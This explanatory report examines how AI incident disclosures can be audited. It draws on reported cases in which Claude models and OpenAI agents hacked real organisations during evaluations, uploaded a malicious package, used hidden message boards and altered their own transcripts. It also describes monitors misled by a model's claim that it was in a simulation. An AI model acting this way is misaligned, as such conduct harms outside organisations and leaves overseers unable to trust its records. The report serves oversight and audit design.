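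Claude, the reviewer in the wider search, could also have cleared an unknown incident because the model's written reasoning was persuasive. The search did find the most worrying of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, but some new monitors that Anthropic tested separately would have missed it. These monitors read a model's written reasoning after a run has ended. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

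By mid-November, no later disclosure appeared to have changed the count of four. METR had signed an agreement to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

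The count also leaves out tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treats that case separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone who wants to know how often Claude models have acted against real organisations needs both sets of results.

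### A revised account of the cause

The September account changed more than the number of incidents.

| | Account of 30 July | Account of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April | January |
| Main explanation | faulty set-up; the models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise | faulty set-up, plus biased reasoning and recklessness by the models |

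In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Its main evidence was the models' own written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

To test the earlier explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than Mythos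 5 had been during the incident to take the outputs as signs of a real system.

An auditor with only the transcript could have confirmed that Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but not that it believed this. Incident forms should therefore have one field for what the model did and wrote, and another for the developer's explanation. The second field should also include the evidence for the explanation, so that readers can tell whether it is based on a quick reading of the transcript or weeks of experiments.

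### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the terms of their access.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and it and the researchers agreed on seven questions. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They did not assess how well OpenAI had handled the incident. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request records. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts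 of the agents' original reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

Under these terms, the investigation provides good evidence of what agents did during the attack on Hugging Face, but little evidence of how the behaviour developed or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Later investigations by OpenAI and METR found that the incident had begun earlier and involved many more agents than OpenAI first reported (*AI Safety*, 2026).

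The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Agents in a set chosen this way will have joined the attack more often than agents in general, though the method is sensible for reconstructing an attack. After the researchers noted gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple text search for traces of the main message board the agents had used. The researchers already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300.

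An outsider can check a simple search rule more easily than a judgement about which transcripts look relevant. But the larger set covers only agents that used the board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that took part made up at most 3.5% of the total.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

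To check how complete the set of transcripts was, the researchers used a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out an agent that posted often, some of the sampled messages would probably have had no match.

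The researchers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some transcripts ended too early. Some messages written by agents in the set were therefore missing, and the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

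A sample of 100 messages can rule out a large gap but not a small one. If 91 of the 100 had a match, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. If one missing agent had written one message in every thousand, the sample would have had only a 10% chance of including any of its messages. Such an agent could still have been important to the attack.

The message board was also the sampling frame for this test, so the test could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same software. The researchers thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. They also found that some agents had exchanged files through outside services.

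Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so an auditor should treat a transcript as a source record only if the agent could not change it or an independent log confirms it.

The researchers couldn't read most of the material themselves because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, which came to more than a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One, for example, failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to private code was malicious.

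This resembles the error of Anthropic's monitors, and there was a further conflict of interest. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them. They checked its work where they could, and they couldn't have done the investigation manually in six days. The results would have been more convincing if another company's model had repeated part of the analysis, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

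### Evidence held by outsiders

An agent that reaches a real system may leave traces there that its developer doesn't control. According to ThePrint, for instance, Hugging Face noticed the attack as a surge of activity on its own systems. Its records also confirm a detail in the transcripts. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost access then.

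Outside organisations often fail to notice an intrusion. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. An auditor who waited for complaints would have missed both cases. A victim's logs are most useful once someone knows which organisation and which days to check.

Conversely, a victim may notice the activity but not know where it came from. In a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. On 16 June the activity increased sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents are believed to have come from OpenAI. According to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI chose not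 to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public in early September.

| Incident | Began | First noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September, by Anthropic | 9 September |
| First three Claude incidents | April or later | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator | early September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | mid-July, by Hugging Face | 16 July |

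An incident report should separately give the date of each of these events and the date the developer notified the victim. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If a form had only one date field and the developer entered the date of disclosure, a regulator would see a new incident in September and might look for its cause in the wrong model.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside volunteer researchers who kept finding new sites that agents had used, one of them within hours of the first Reuters report. According to Fortune (2026), the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period the original report covered. One researcher found that agents had collected passcodes people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

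*Early Rogue AI Agent Activity and Attempts to Hack Found on urlquery.net* (2026), by Jack Cable and colleagues at Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, reports the earliest of these findings. It describes the March probing of public data providers that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, which the agents began when ordinary data retrieval failed. The finding shows that outsiders can detect some agent activity without a developer's help, but it doesn't show how much they miss. They can search only the sites and public services where agents left traces.

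Official notices can provide further leads. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026) cites a statement by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, about an OpenAI incident, and a 15 October advisory about unauthorised access to Indian systems by agents under evaluation. An auditor could ask the affected bodies for the times and network addresses in their logs, then search the developer's records for them.

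### An audit that combines these checks

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. But an incident log includes only events that somebody has recognised. An audit also needs a register of all runs, in which software automatically creates an entry when each run starts. Each entry should give the run number, model, test environment, start time and transcript location.

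The auditor compares this register with the list of transcripts that the developer searched. If the register has 160,000 cybersecurity runs and the search covered 141,006, the developer has to search the other 18,994 or explain what happened to them. This comparison would have revealed the set missing from Anthropic's July search. The auditor can check the register against chip use and outside evaluators' invoices.

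The register should also include runs on outside evaluators' own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the tests in which Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions, so Anthropic might not have found them by searching its own files. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. A regulator could ask every evaluator to do such a scan and report how many runs it covered.

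Agents should also have no access to the records or the systems that make them. As an agent works, one system should copy each of its actions to storage that nobody can overwrite, and another should log all network traffic leaving the test environment. At OpenAI, these records would have revealed the altered transcripts and filled many of the gaps. At Anthropic, the network log would have shown traffic leaving a January evaluation that was supposed to be offline. The developer should keep the records for at least two years, because a developer that deleted them after six months would have lost the January transcript before anyone looked for it.

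Next, software screens every run in the register. Random sampling would probably have missed all six runs that automated screening found in Anthropic's July search. At least one screen should cover only the agent's actions and their results, without its written reasoning. This might have prevented the error Anthropic's monitors made in the Mythos 5 case. In the experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies recognised signs of a real system more readily when they lacked the earlier context, which supports this idea. Another screen should include the reasoning, since a model may write down a plan before its actions look suspicious.

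People then read some of the transcripts that the screens didn't flag. A simple random sample would be of little use after a search as large as Anthropic's second one. Even if reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, as many as 472,000 others could still contain an incident. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on where a mistake is most likely, such as runs that a screen cleared despite outside traffic. If the Anthropic monitors that read the reasoning had been the only screen, the Mythos 5 run would have been in this group.

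The auditor should also collect events from outside sources such as victims' logs, public registries, researchers and news reports, then look for the run behind each event and the incident report about that run. The wiki moderator's records could have led her to the agents in June, long before Reuters reported on them. She should be free to follow events outside the developer's proposed dates, which would have overcome the main limit on the investigation at OpenAI. If she has two independent lists of incidents, she can estimate how many are missing from both, but with only a handful of incidents the estimate would be very rough.

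Finally, two reviewers compare every field of the filed report with the transcripts and logs, and mark each field as confirmed, contradicted or unsupported. If Anthropic's July account had been a legal filing, the reviewers would have confirmed that the six runs existed. They would have marked as unsupported the explanation that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, because the only evidence was what the models had written. With a complete register, they would also have found that the earliest incident was in January, not April.

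This step also catches placeholder values. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists Anthropic's first three incidents under 30 July, the day of the announcement, with a note that this date is a fallback. An auditor with the transcripts could supply the real dates.

It makes a big difference whether the auditor can do these checks herself. Wijk and colleagues had to request each set of records, so they first received transcripts that OpenAI had selected. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems in October as employees have. With this access, an auditor can run her own search. At the other extreme, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own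 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it but not incidents that the company left out.

### What it would cost

Developers could object that these checks are too expensive. The investigation at OpenAI cost about $400,000 in computing for roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, analysing all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search would cost about $43 million.

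But most transcripts don't need such close analysis. In Anthropic's wider search, only 1.9% of transcripts were sent on after the first scan. If the same share of the 141,006 runs needed close analysis, that would be about 2,700 runs, at a total cost of roughly $830,000. The true share would probably be higher, since cybersecurity tests contain more network addresses than most transcripts. On the other hand, the transcripts at OpenAI were exceptionally long, which would make the estimate too high. Even so, $830,000 is a lot of money for a small company, so a regulator could require the full design only from developers of the most capable models and let others audit a few types of run.

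It is best to set up the register and the protected logs before an incident, because nobody can create them afterwards. A developer that can build only part of the design should start with these two and postpone some of the analysis.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Transcripts can contain private information about people with no connection to the developer. In one of the Claude incidents, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but said in July that it couldn't yet release the others without putting the affected organisations at risk.

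An auditor can read transcripts on the developer's premises, as with compute records. The developer can mask passwords and personal details, and the auditor can ask to see a masked passage only if it affects her conclusion. Automated screening would usually be enough for customers' conversations, with no human reading them unless a screen flags something serious. Most of the incidents in this section happened in evaluations, where customers' privacy is a much smaller concern.

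Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may be part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the details would have helped other companies speed up as well, increasing the risks METR worries about.

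That may be a good reason to keep such details from the public, but it is a weak reason to keep them from a regulator. An auditor could give the regulator a full report and publish a shorter one, with a statement of where the developer removed material and whether the removals affected the conclusions. METR already negotiates the right to publish such a statement. A developer should rarely need to redact the dates, the number of runs or the harm from an incident report, since these reveal almost nothing about how it builds its models.

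### The effect on disclosure

Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and published results that embarrassed it. If an auditor treats every later correction as evidence of a false report, other companies may decide to search less or publish nothing. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their own work might discourage developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows how the hope of future access can affect a report even without payment.

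A regulator can reduce this pressure by treating a first report as provisional. The developer would report quickly, list the runs it had searched, and send a corrected version by a fixed date. It would face no penalty for correcting an error it found itself, but could still be penalized for hiding an incident it knew about or failing to keep the register. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, so that the developer couldn't exclude them from the next investigation because of an unwelcome finding.

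Developers that publish incident counts should also state how many transcripts they searched, so that those who search thoroughly don't look worse for finding more incidents. Anthropic's four incidents came from a search of about 481 million transcripts.
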